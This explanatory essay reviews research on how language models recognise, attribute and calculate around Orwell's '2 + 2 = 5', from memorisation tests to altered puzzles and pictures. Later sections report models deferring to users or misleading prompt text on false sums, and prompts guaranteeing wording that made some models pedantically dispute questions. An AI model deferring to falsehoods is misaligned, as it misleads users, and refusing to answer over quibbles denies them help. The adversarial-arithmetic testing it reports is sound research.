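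The researchers tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT on 100 random passages from each of 571 works of fiction. One researcher tried the task without looking anything up and scored 0%, and answering "Mary" every time would have scored 0.6%. On *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, GPT-4 scored 57% and ChatGPT 30%. GPT-4 scored 98% on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* but averaged 3.3% on a set of bestsellers. Both models, now obsolete, already scored far higher on Orwell's novel than on most books.

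The model doesn't have to give the title in this test, though, and a high score has two possible explanations. The model may remember the passage. Or it may recognise the book from a detail such as a telescreen, the two-way television used to watch Winston at home, and then guess "Winston", which would often be right because the novel follows him almost throughout. The second explanation involves less memory of the text but is closer to what we mean by recognition.

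Another experiment by Chang and colleagues gives clearer evidence of attribution. They gave GPT-4 250-word passages and asked when each book first came out. Its average error was 0.6 years for the tenth of books with the highest name-cloze scores and 14.5 years for the lowest tenth. A model that estimated the date from vocabulary and references to technology should not do so much better on the high-scoring books. The researchers suggest that the model may first identify the book and then recall its date.

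The study also found that when GPT-4 and ChatGPT gave a wrong name, it was more likely to belong to a character from a book they had memorised than to one from a book they had not. A similar bias towards memorised books could lead a model to credit Orwell with Dostoevsky's remark about twice two making five.

*OWL* (2025) tests attribution directly, separately from the name cloze. It uses passages that include a character's name, the same passages with the name hidden, and passages that never had one. The distinction matters because a name like "Winston" identifies the book to anyone who has heard of it. Accuracy was high on famous works such as *Alice in Wonderland* and *Of Mice and Men*, but close to zero on less prominent works and on translations that the models were unlikely to have seen. "2 + 2 = 5" should be difficult to attribute because it has no names, no prose style and only five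 symbols. However, it is far more famous than an average paragraph of the novel, which may outweigh those difficulties.

### Why a link may work in only one direction

A model that can say what Winston writes in the dust may still be unable to say where "2 + 2 = 5" comes from. Suppose its training text contains the sentence "In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Winston traces 2+2=5 on a café table." Because the title comes first, training on that sentence raises the probability of the equation given the title. A user who asks for the source needs the probability of the title given the equation. Bayes' rule connects the two:

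$$P(\text{title} \mid \text{equation}) = \frac{P(\text{equation} \mid \text{title}) \times P(\text{title})}{P(\text{equation})}$$

But nothing in next-token training makes a network apply this rule to what it has learned.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They trained a model on sentences about invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time", so that the facts could not have appeared in its earlier training data. For some celebrities the name always came before the description, and for others it always came after. According to the summary in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), a model tested in the opposite order was no more likely to produce the right answer than a random word.

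Later work suggests that the reversal curse comes partly from training methods, and that changing them can reduce it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learns by filling gaps in a text. On one reversal task GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%, and a modified training method raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and also found large improvements on reversal tasks.

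The reversal curse is one reason a model might be able to recite a book but not name it. In a copy of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the title comes before the text. A model trained on the novel alone would learn to predict Orwell's sentences from what precedes them, but it would get little training in going from a sentence back to the title. It would have to learn that from other documents, such as a study guide that quotes a line and then names the book.

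Many of these documents exist for "2 + 2 = 5", so the curse probably has little effect there. Golovneva and colleagues point out that it persists even after training on trillions of tokens because most facts are rare, and a rare fact may never appear in both orders. The curse is more likely to affect the older history of the phrase. A model might correctly describe Sieyès's complaint about the nation's "common will" when asked about him, yet fail to name him when given the complaint.

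### Signs of recognition inside the network

All these tests depend on what a model writes, so they miss a reference that the model recognised but did not mention. A signal inside the network could reveal that recognition.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found something similar for the names of people and works, such as athletes and films. They used *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that break a model's activations into simpler components similar to the features in Anthropic's attribution graphs. Some components indicated whether the model recognised a name as one it could recall facts about.

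The researchers found these signals in a base model and then altered them in the chat model made from it. This changed whether the chat model refused to answer, and it disrupted the attention that normally carries facts about a name to the end of the prompt, where the model begins its reply. The signals therefore affected the model's behaviour, which a linear probe alone could not have shown.

Ferrando's team studied names, and an equation made of five very common symbols might not produce the same kind of signal. If it did, a researcher could compare "2 + 2 = 5" with "2 + 2 = 6", which is equally false but much less famous. A signal that appeared only for "2 + 2 = 5" would be good evidence of recognition, even if the reply never mentioned Orwell. It would not show what the model had recognised, or whether the model could report why the equation was familiar.

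### Altered and partial allusions

Traditional software for finding allusions looks for words that two texts share. As *Retrieving Biblical Intertextual References in Karen Blixen's Seven Gothic Tales* (2026) explains, this works well for quotations and near-quotations but less well for paraphrases and allusions. It would work especially badly for "2 + 2 = 5", because a search for texts that share its symbols would return many ordinary arithmetic exercises. It would also miss the best-known reworking of Orwell's torture scene, a 1992 episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, because the episode contains neither the equation nor the fingers that Orwell's interrogator holds up. Instead, an interrogator shows Captain Picard four lights and demands that he see five.

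Language models can compare meaning as well as wording, but *Quantitative Intertextuality from the Digital Humanities Perspective* (2025), a survey, lists a shortage of reliable benchmarks among the field's main problems. Such benchmarks are hard to build partly because known allusions are scattered across commentaries, indexes and case studies. *Loci Similes* (2026) draws on sources like these to collect 1,490 confirmed cases of Latin authors such as Jerome echoing earlier ones such as Cicero, often without signalling it.

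Cameron (2026), in *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'*, looked for echoes of the King James Bible in the novels of Cormac McCarthy. The system combined a search for rare shared words with several language models, which judged possible matches and also read the novels for themselves. Of 115 allusions that scholars had already documented, it found 62, or 54%. The rate depended heavily on what McCarthy had done to his source:

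| Type of allusion | Share found |
|---|---|
| Biblical style colliding with a very different one | 80% |
| Direct quotation | 75% |
| Reversal of the original meaning | 59% |
| Verbal echo | 50% |
| Parody | 42% |
| Transformed imagery | 30% |

Picard's four lights would belong in the bottom row. A slogan such as "Freedom is the freedom to say that two plus two make five" would be a reversal, since Winston wrote "four" in his diary.

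These percentages measure a whole system, not any one model. An allusion that the early search stages missed might never reach a model that could recognise it, and Cameron attributes most of the misses to those stages. In one part of the system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read McCarthy without any biblical text in its prompt and named the verses that his sentences seemed to echo. Cameron included this step for sentences like "the last and the first suffer equally", which has no unusual words but recalls a verse in Mark's Gospel. A model reading the newspaper column about the minister must do something similar.

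A model might also seem to recognise an allusion because its training data included a critic's discussion of it. To test this, Cameron had a language model write passages imitating McCarthy, with biblical echoes planted in them. No critic had discussed these passages, and Cameron concluded from the results that the models were comparing texts, not repeating scholarship. An evaluator could run the same test for Orwell by writing allusions to "2 + 2 = 5" that appear nowhere online.

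### When the same words may be literal

Idioms are ambiguous in much the same way as "2 + 2 = 5". The phrase "against the grain" can describe sanding that damages wood or a decision that feels wrong. Researchers have tested models on this kind of ambiguity much more than on literary references, so research on idioms is some of the closest published work to the "2 + 2 = 5" problem.

In earlier idiom tests, the literal examples often changed the form of the phrase, as in "the bucket was kicked by him", so a model could tell literal from figurative uses without using the context. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2024), in *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity*, removed this clue by building a dataset, DICE, in which each idiom keeps the same form in both uses. It has 402 idioms in 2,066 sentences. GPT-4 drafted the literal sentences and trained linguists checked them, while the figurative ones came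 from existing collections. The models had to label each use as literal or figurative.

On DICE, GPT-4o labelled about 84% of the sentences correctly, but it got every sentence right for only 49% of the idioms. Llama 3.1 405B scored 88% on sentences and 60% on idioms. Mi and colleagues treat the drop between the two scores as evidence that the models rely on shallow cues rather than context. The drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because independent errors would also produce one. DICE has about five sentences per idiom, so a model with an independent 84% chance on each sentence would get all five right for about 42% of idioms ($0.84^5 \approx 0.42$). GPT-4o did slightly better than that. Its errors show that it sometimes misread the context, but the stricter score adds little evidence beyond the 84% score.

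Some weaker models are biased towards figurative readings. Llama 2 70B labelled every figurative use correctly for 93% of idioms, but labelled every literal use correctly for only 25%. It had mostly learned to answer "figurative" whenever it saw an idiom. The equivalent mistake with "2 + 2 = 5" would be to bring up Orwell every time, even when a child wants her homework checked. An evaluator who tested only literary contexts would mistake this habit for an ability to recognise when the equation is a quotation.

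Phelps, Wilkens and colleagues (2025), in *Stands to Reason*, gave DICE to models that write out their reasoning before answering. The three larger models, with 14 to 70 billion weights, scored about 0.86 out of 1. Reasoning raised the scores of two of them and slightly lowered the third's. The larger models' written reasoning usually defined the idiom accurately even when they gave the wrong label, so most of these errors came from misjudging the sentence rather than from not recognising the phrase.

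An experiment with two smaller models separates the two abilities more clearly. These models often could not define the idioms, so Phelps and colleagues added a larger model's definitions to the prompts. The smallest model's score then rose from 0.58 to 0.66 on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Neither small model improved on DICE, so the definitions did not help them decide whether a writer was using a phrase with its defined meaning.

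Phelps's team also examined 15 apparent errors on DICE from each model. For the larger models, they judged 40% to 47% of these answers to be valid, because the official label was wrong or the sentence was ambiguous. An accurate model makes few real mistakes, so faulty questions account for a large share of its apparent errors even if they are a much smaller share of DICE. Any test of "2 + 2 = 5" would also have disputed labels, since people will disagree about whether some uses allude to Orwell.

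Without context, a model has to fall back on a default reading. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) asked models what an idiom meant without putting it in a sentence, and found that they consistently favoured one reading. Models that favoured the figurative meaning generally did better on figurative uses. Mixtral, which hardly favoured either reading, scored best on literal uses. Showing a model only "2 + 2 = 5" would reveal its default reading, but not whether it can change that reading when the context changes.

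A researcher can also measure which reading a model leans towards without asking it to explain anything. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) does this by comparing the probabilities of different next words. If the reason someone kicked the bucket is that he was "old" or "sick", this suggests that he died, whereas "angry" or "mad" suggests that he kicked a real bucket. For a sentence containing "2 + 2 = 5", the competing words might be "propaganda", which fits the quotation, and "miscalculated", which fits an arithmetic error.

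The comparison with idioms has limits. The literal reading of an idiom is usually possible, while "2 + 2 = 5" is false in ordinary arithmetic, so a model that can add has an extra clue that the writer may mean something else. But a reader can understand "against the grain" without naming a source. DICE also requires only one label per sentence, whereas the pupil's question about her teacher's equation needs an answer about both the sum and the allusion.

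### Explaining what an allusion does

There is the least evidence about explanation, because a program can't mark an explanation against a single correct text. Idiom researchers have begun to separate explanation from simpler skills. *IdiomX A Multilingual Benchmark for Idiom Understanding, Retrieval, and Interpretation* (2026), for instance, scores interpreting an idiom separately from detecting one. Explanations of literary allusions are harder to mark because critics disagree about the allusions.

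*Retrieving Biblical Intertextual References in Karen Blixen's Seven Gothic Tales* reviews earlier experiments in which models made original observations about literary connections but also proposed connections that do not exist. In one case, giving a model literary theory and worked examples made it more sensitive to subtle relationships. Experts still had to check the results, because a fluent explanation of an imaginary allusion can look much like a good explanation of a real one.

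Asking a model about different uses of "2 + 2 = 5" could reveal whether it is giving a stock explanation. In the café scene of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the equation marks Winston's defeat, but on Guminer's Soviet poster it celebrates the workers' enthusiasm. A model that explains every use as a symbol of totalitarian lies will be right about the novel but miss the poster's intended meaning.

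## Can recognising a string spoil the calculation?

Recognising a string may make a model calculate worse. In the closest documented case, people noticed in 2024 that several chatbots called 9.11 larger than 9.8. As decimals, 9.8 is larger, because it equals 9.80. But 9.11 does come after 9.8 in other settings. Verse 9:11 of a book of the Bible follows verse 9:8, 11 September follows 8 September, and version 9.11 of a program is newer than version 9.8. A model that picks up one of these associations could wrongly answer that 9.11 is the larger decimal.

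### Bible verses in a decimal comparison

In *Monitor* (October 2024), Meng, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, investigated the mistake. Their tool, also called Monitor, shows which neurons in Llama-3.1-8B are active on a prompt and lets a user switch them off. When the model compared 9.8 with 9.11, some of the active neurons were associated with the September 11 attacks and others with Bible verses.

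The model got 55% of 1,280 comparisons right, little better than guessing. With 500 Bible-verse neurons switched off, it got 76% right. Switching off random neurons instead left accuracy between 54% and 57%, so the gain did not come simply from having fewer active neurons. A combined intervention did slightly better, at 79% according to the study's table but 77% according to its text.

A rise of 21 points over 1,280 questions is far too large to be luck, and it amounts to correcting nearly half of the model's errors. Its cause is less certain. Meng's team caution that many concepts may distract the model at once, so Bible verses need not be the main cause. They also note that a neuron can have several roles, and that their choice of neurons may be overfitted, meaning that it suits these comparisons better than others.

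*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once, which slightly changes the point about several roles. If that also holds for Llama, a Bible-verse neuron that is active on "9.11" is probably contributing only one concept there, though that concept may not be Bible verses. The same neuron might respond to chapter and verse in one text and to numbered sections or decimals in another, and switching it off would remove whichever of these was causing the model's error.

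Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, give further reasons to be careful with labels. They used sparse autoencoders to extract labelled features from Llama 3.1. Strengthening a feature could change what the model wrote, but the effect depended heavily on the layer, the context and the size of the change. They also had trouble distinguishing features with similar themes. They point out that an automatic label describes the texts on which a feature is active, not what the feature does to the output. Transluce's intervention meets part of this objection by showing that the neurons affected the answer, but it doesn't show that they did so through an association with scripture.

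A reader who commented on *Introducing Transluce*, the founders' launch letter, described a similar repair. Llama had answered that "berry" contains no r's. The reader found active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. With those neurons off, Llama counted two r's. This is only an anecdote about one prompt, from someone who had been looking for such a fix for a while, but it fits the same pattern, in which a short string's well-known second meaning interferes with a simple task.

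### The same error, traced to the layout of the prompt

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) gives a different account of the error in the chat version of the same model, where the error depended on the prompt's layout. The model called 9.11 larger when the question came in a question-and-answer layout or in its official chat layout, but answered correctly when a plain "Answer:" followed the question.

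Sandoval traced the difference to attention in layer 10 of the model's 32 layers. Attention in that layer is split among 32 *heads*, each of which can draw on different earlier tokens. Copying the layer's attention output from a successful run into a failing one corrected the answer, and copying in the other direction produced the error. Copying at layer 9 or layer 11 had no useful effect. Sandoval reports that any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads were enough to correct the answer, while the odd-numbered heads never worked.

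Several details in the paper conflict. The main text gives "Q: … A:" as a failing layout, but the appendix gives it as the working one. One figure shows complete success with single even-numbered heads, although the text states that seven or fewer always fail. A head's number within its layer is also close to arbitrary, so a clean split between odd and even would be surprising. Sandoval set the model to choose its most likely token every time, so repeating one prompt 1,000 times for the main result was close to making a single observation.

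The repair also has a narrow range. Sandoval tried five pairs of decimals and found the error in two. Copying the attention output fixed 9.8 against 9.11 but not 10.9 against 10.11. That is one success in two, although Sandoval describes it as success on 80% of pairs. It remains plausible that layout affects this comparison and that attention in layer 10 carries some of the effect.

That much is compatible with Transluce's account. A change of layout could alter what attention in layer 10 delivers to the end of the prompt, and so how strongly later neurons favour a date or a verse. Sandoval found that successful and failing runs shared 16 of the 20 features examined at layer 10 but activated them at different strengths. This looks more like competition between readings than a separate faulty circuit. Sandoval tried to correct the answer by adjusting eight suspect neurons and failed, whereas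 Transluce switched off hundreds. Both results would be explained if many neurons each had a small influence.

The layout result could also be explained without Bible verses, because the model might compare 11 with 8 as whole numbers in some layouts and not in others. A researcher could test how the two explanations are related by copying the attention output to correct the answer, then measuring the activity of the Bible-verse neurons. If the neurons became less active, the explanations would describe stages of one process, but if they stayed as active as before, the explanations would describe different causes.

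Sandoval's other pairs do not quite fit either explanation. The model correctly compared 8.7 with 8.12 in both layouts, although 8.12, like 9.11, can be a verse or a date. Perhaps 9.11 is a special case because of the September 11 attacks, but five pairs are too few to tell.

### When a likely answer beats the right one

These studies concern one error in one small model. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) made an early, more general argument that a system trained on next-token prediction, also called autoregression, should do better at any task when the right answer is likely text, even if likelihood has nothing to do with the task. The researchers found, for example, that models were better at reversing a list of words when the reversed list was a probable sequence.

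Bayes' rule gives a convenient way to describe the competition:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) \propto P(\text{question} \mid \text{answer}) \times P(\text{answer})$$

The first factor on the right is how well an answer fits this particular question, and the second is how common the answer is in text. Suppose a model's calculation is unreliable, so that the right answer fits only nine times as well as a famous wrong one, and the wrong one is 100 times as common. The wrong answer is then about 11 times as likely. If a better calculation made the right answer fit 10,000 times as well, the right answer would be 100 times as likely. These numbers are invented, and the formula describes an influence on the output, not a step that the network carries out. Still, it suggests that familiarity should cause the most errors where the calculation is weak.

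It also suggests why the famous "2 + 2 = 5" almost never makes a model get a bare "2 + 2" wrong. The calculation is easy and "2 + 2 = 4" is far more common in print than Orwell's version, so both factors favour 4 unless the café scene or a user insisting on 5 comes before the question.

Training a model to reason before it answers reduces its bias toward probable text but doesn't remove it, at least in the first model of that kind. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the earlier experiments on a preview of OpenAI's o1. One task was to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The model decoded 92% of messages correctly when the hidden text was highly probable and 47% when it was highly improbable, although the rule was the same. It also used more reasoning tokens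 on the improbable ones.

o1 did much better than its predecessors on unusual versions of familiar tasks. It formed acronyms from the second letter of each word 99.9% of the time, against 100% for first letters. A gap returned when McCoy and colleagues made the work harder. Given lists of words that all began with *i*, o1 was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. That fits the idea that familiarity matters most when a model is near the limit of what it can do. o1 is long obsolete, and later models may have a limit well beyond tasks like these.

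In an older task called the *memo trap*, the familiar answer conflicts with an instruction. The task was one of the winners of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models did worse (McKenzie et al., 2023). A typical prompt asks for a quotation that ends in the word "heavy" and supplies the opening, "Absence makes the heart grow", which the proverb completes with "fonder". Larger models of that period gave the familiar ending more often, presumably because they had learned the proverbs better.

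An Orwell version could ask for an ending with the digit 4 and then quote the café scene from *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as far as "2+2=". Only the model's memory of the novel would favour 5, because the instruction and the arithmetic both favour 4.

### Famous puzzles with one detail changed

A memo trap tests whether a model can depart from familiar wording. Altered puzzles require more, because the model has to detect that a familiar solution no longer applies. Routine changes to the numbers in test questions do not require this, because the method of solution stays the same.

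Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a set of 158 such pairs in Chinese for *Recitation over Reasoning*. Seventeen people collected simple puzzles, mostly brain-teasers and reasoning problems for children, and changed each one as little as possible so that it needed a completely different solution. In one original, two cars 300 kilometres apart drive towards each other at 60 and 70 kilometres an hour and meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, a single changed Chinese character makes the cars drive away from each other, so they never meet.

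The researchers tested each model five times on every puzzle and used GPT-4o to mark the answers. In another version, they guaranteed in the prompt that the wording was correct and told the model to follow it literally.

| Model | Original puzzles | Altered puzzles | Altered, with wording guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86% | 23% | 26% |
| OpenAI o1 | 86% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 81% | 27% | 37% |
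| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with long reasoning | 80% | 25% | 29% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without it | 77% | 27% | 35% |

Long reasoning did not help with the altered puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about equally well with and without it, and o1 and DeepSeek-R1 had no clear advantage over GPT-4.5, which answered without a long reasoning stage.

The guarantee in the last column addresses the objection that a model might reasonably treat a one-character change to a famous puzzle as a typing error and answer the famous version. That would be a decision about the user's intentions rather than a failure to reason. This may explain some of the drop, since the guarantee reduced the average fall from 52 points to 47, but most of the drop remained. The guarantee also made some models pedantic about ordinary wording, and Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original puzzles fell from 82% to 44%. When asked whether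 a game was fair, models would dispute the definition of fairness instead of answering.

Remembering the original puzzle can hurt a model's performance on an altered version, but showing the model the original and its solution first improved scores. Among nine leading models, the average gain on the altered puzzles was about five points, or about 12 points when combined with the guarantee. Seeing both versions presumably makes the difference easier to notice.

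Models did worst on puzzles that the change had made impossible. Yan and colleagues included 32 of these in the text set, and without extra help no model recognised more than 15% of them as impossible. With the guarantee and one worked example of an impossible puzzle, GPT-4.5 reached 58%, but DeepSeek-R1 reached only 11%.

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 altered versions of 25 well-known logic puzzles. They use the term "phantom recall" for the same failure, in which a model remembers a solution that no longer fits. Of five small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B gave the most correct final answers, with 74, and Mistral 7B the fewest, with 33. The researchers rewrote a puzzle when a model gave an unintended but logically valid answer, so ambiguous questions are less likely to explain the errors.

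The best evidence that memory itself causes the errors comes from newer models. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and removed the trick from each. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and counting the days is enough to explain it.

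Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every question ten times with extended reasoning off. A hundred people each answered six questions.

| | Real riddles | Riddles without the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

People found the altered riddles much easier, so the changes did not simply make them harder. In 90.8% of the models' errors on these riddles, the model invented a trick where there was none. Unintended answers still received credit if they made logical sense.

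Fascendini and colleagues also measured how well each model had memorised the riddles by giving it the first 40% of each one and asking for the rest. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original (odds ratio 1.43, where 1 means no relationship) and the less likely it was to solve the altered version (0.76). A model that was just bad at riddles should have done worse on both. This is a correlation, and famous riddles may differ from obscure ones in other ways, but we would expect it if remembering the old answer interferes with finding the new one.

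The same could be done with the equation. Suppose a prompt describes an interrogator who forces a prisoner to say that 2 + 3 = 5, and asks whether the prisoner's statement is true. A model that recognised the resemblance to *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and relied on it instead of doing the sum would wrongly call the statement false.

### Four stripes on an Adidas shoe

Pictures allow a cleaner test, because researchers can check that a model knows the normal version and then change one visible detail. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, using models that accept both images and text. They added a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo, a fifth leg to a puma and a third leg to a chicken, and similarly altered flags, chess sets and game boards. They asked neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal has.

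All five models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers gave the familiar number or verdict. Accuracy was 2.1% for animals' legs and 17.6% for shoe brand logos. The researchers later tested GPT-5 and Grok-4, which did similarly badly.

A perfect score on normal pictures doesn't prove that a model can count, since it could have answered from memory. Some of the pictures would also be hard to count for other reasons. The models got only 22% right on new grids of dots and tally marks, which have no famous version, though more than half of their wrong answers followed the pattern in the surrounding cells.

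Other results connect the errors to recognition more directly. Removing the background from the pictures raised accuracy by 21 points to 38% and lowered the share of familiar answers to 35%. Printing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", on the picture lowered accuracy by another two to six points. A linear probe on the part of the network that processes images could read the number of legs with 95% accuracy, so the models seem to have had the right number available without using it.

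*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) addressed the doubt about counting ability by keeping most of the numbers small. The team made 554 pairs of pictures, such as a normal rabbit and one with four ears, and asked multiple-choice questions about them. People got 98.9% of the normal pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones right. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. On the altered pictures, the models chose the familiar number 39.1% of the time and another wrong number only 11.4% of the time, so most of their errors were not random miscounts.

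A high score on normal pictures did not guarantee a high score on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, scored highest on the normal pictures, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right. Gemma-4-31B, a much smaller open model from Google, got 64.6% of the altered ones right. Models were also far more likely to give the familiar number when the researchers had removed a part than when they had added one.

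Alzahrani and colleagues then tried to weaken the effect. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, which suggests that the picture, not the name, triggered the usual number. Four other changes weakened the effect a little.

| Change | Average gain on altered pictures |
|---|---|
| Blurring everything except the parts to count | 4.3 points |
| Warning that some pictures had unrealistic counts | 4.3 points |
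| Allowing four open models to reason before answering | 3.8 points |
| Strengthening attention to the relevant parts in 14 open models | 3.3 points |

These gains are consistent with interference from recognition, but they are small compared with the 42-point gap. The last gain is an upper estimate, because the researchers reported the best of 12 settings for each model. Blurring is also a weak test, because the shape of a leg or wing often identifies the animal. The study therefore provides stronger evidence of where the models fail than of why they do.

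Making the usual answer prominent in the question gives a comparable result. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) did this as a stress test in *Seeing What Is Actually There*. GPT-5's score fell from 78.3% on original pictures to 46.7% on altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. Cropped and enlarged views of the altered detail helped these two models but did little for several open models, and sometimes lowered their scores. These results combine the effect of the picture with the effect of the hint in the question, so they are weaker evidence about recognition alone.

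The memo trap raised the possibility that interference grows with size, because larger models remember more. The evidence from pictures is mixed. Vo and colleagues found that the larger models in two open families were more biased towards familiar answers than the smaller ones. In *CounterCount*, larger models generally did better, with Gemma 3 as the exception. A larger model has stronger memories but also a better grasp of the task, and either can determine its answer.

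### How current models do

Current models do well on puzzles in their original form. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on human-written puzzles. All but three of the 75 puzzles tagged as riddles were solved by at least one model. The puzzles that no model solved included many that hid information in their presentation. However, a high score on unaltered riddles can't show whether familiarity interferes, because the remembered answer is also the right one.

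In the 2026 figures, models answered roughly half of the altered items correctly, but almost all of these results come from models that answered without extended reasoning. The figures include models from the middle of the year but not the strongest ones released since. Performance also varies widely between models. In the riddle experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro took the altered version literally in the large majority of cases, while each of the other eight models invented a trick more than a third of the time. Memorising the original therefore does not inevitably cause interference.

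It is less clear whether reasoning solves the problem. In 2025, the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 failed most of the altered Chinese puzzles. On a subset of picture questions, Vo and colleagues found that accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then fell. The fall doesn't prove that extra reasoning caused mistakes, because models may reason longest about the questions they find hardest. o3 used no reasoning tokens on 36% of the questions, and o4-mini, when given software tools to crop and enlarge pictures, used them on only 30%. If a model doesn't check a familiar picture, its ability to check doesn't help, and the same would be true of a familiar sum.

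## Why would a model say that two and two make five?

A familiar association can make a model calculate wrongly, but writing "2 + 2 = 5" is not always a mistake. The model may have added wrongly, copied a false statement from the prompt or deferred to a user who believes it. It may also be answering within a fiction or completing Orwell's sentence, in which case 5 can be the right reply. The output looks the same in all five cases, so an evaluator has to change the prompt and check whether the answer changes to tell them apart.

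| Possible cause | Change to the prompt | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalculation | Send the sum alone in a new conversation | Still wrong |
| Copying a false statement | Leave "2 + 2 = 5" in the prompt, but have the user call it wrong | Still 5 |
| Deferring to the user | Make the same change | 4 |
| Answering within a fiction | Ask what two and two make outside the story | 4 |
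| Completing the quotation | Rewrite the story so that the tyrant insists on 7 | Still 5 |

No single check is conclusive, and the answer can have more than one cause. Asking the model why it answered 5 is less useful, because a model's explanation of its own arithmetic can be wrong, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's was.

### Misleading text around a sum

In 2023, a little misleading text could make leading models get the simplest sums wrong. In *Frontier Language Models Are Not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic*, a Google DeepMind study, Freeman, Culp and colleagues (2023) put such text between a one-digit sum and the request for its answer. The models they tested, all now obsolete, included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2, and every one made errors. The Claude models were the most robust, and larger versions of PaLM 2 were not clearly better than smaller ones.

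The errors look more like copying than miscalculation. Most of the misleading text argued for one particular wrong number, and getting a model to give that number was almost as easy as getting any wrong answer. If the models had been adding badly, their answers should have been more scattered. One successful argument added 2 and 2 to get 4, then set 4 equal to 5, and the model gave the wrong answer even though the prompt contained the right one.

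Newer models resist repeated falsehoods much better than older ones. Financial Express' *Why AI still gets things wrong, even when it sounds confident* describes a *Scientific Reports* study in which researchers repeated 100 falsehoods, such as "a square has five sides", up to 50 times in a conversation. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of them at first but accepted 18 after 50 repetitions. Across seven models, agreement rates ranged from 12.3% for GPT-3.5 to about 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because the user supplied the falsehoods, these rates don't separate copying the user's words from deferring to the user.

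### A side effect of training against false sums

Freeman and colleagues also trained a version of PaLM 2 to resist the misleading text, rewarding it whenever the right number appeared in its reply. The training worked well but not completely. When the prompt asked for 2 + 2 and then stated that the answer was 10, the original model immediately rated 10 as more likely than 4. The trained model did so only once the prompt contained thousands of copies of the false answer.

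During training, the researchers also tested whether the model could still copy text after seeing two examples. The texts were random digits, random characters, true equations such as 2 + 2 = 4 and false ones such as 2 + 2 = 5. After about 1,000 training steps, copying scores fell sharply. They fell much further for equations than for random strings, whether the equations were true or false. The model's accuracy at adding numbers mentioned in short stories did not change, so the training had damaged its ability to handle an equation as text but not its arithmetic.

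One explanation is that the two skills conflict. A model must disregard misleading text in the prompt to answer a sum correctly, but it must reproduce a false statement unchanged to copy "2 + 2 = 5". The training rewarded only right answers, so the model may have started to treat every equation as a sum to solve. A chat model that does this might change "2 + 2 = 5" to "2 + 2 = 4" in a student's essay on propaganda, where the error is a deliberate allusion.

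The result for true equations limits this explanation. A model that only corrected falsehoods would change 2 + 2 = 5 to 2 + 2 = 4, but it would still copy 2 + 2 = 4 perfectly. The two skills could conflict on true equations only if the model had stopped reproducing equations altogether, perhaps writing just "4" instead.

Overfitting to the narrow training task explains the collapse equally well, because it can make a model worse at other tasks whether or not they conflict with that one. The model also got worse at copying random characters, which contain no claim for it to correct. When the researchers used 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, the collapse happened about 500 steps later, which is typical of overfitting. The failed copies could help decide between the explanations. If they were mostly answers alone, the model was probably solving the equations, whereas garbled text would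 suggest more general damage.

Scores also fell sharply on a test in which models name a film from a row of emoji. This task is similar to recognising "2 + 2 = 5", since in both cases a few symbols stand for a well-known work. Training on sums may have weakened the model's cultural recognition, or it may only have shortened its answers. The training had taught the model to reply to sums with only a number, and the film test was scored by how far the model's wording overlapped with the expected answer. If the model became equally terse about films, its score could fall even when it recognised them. Scores also fell sharply on general-knowledge questions, so the decline was not specific to cultural references.

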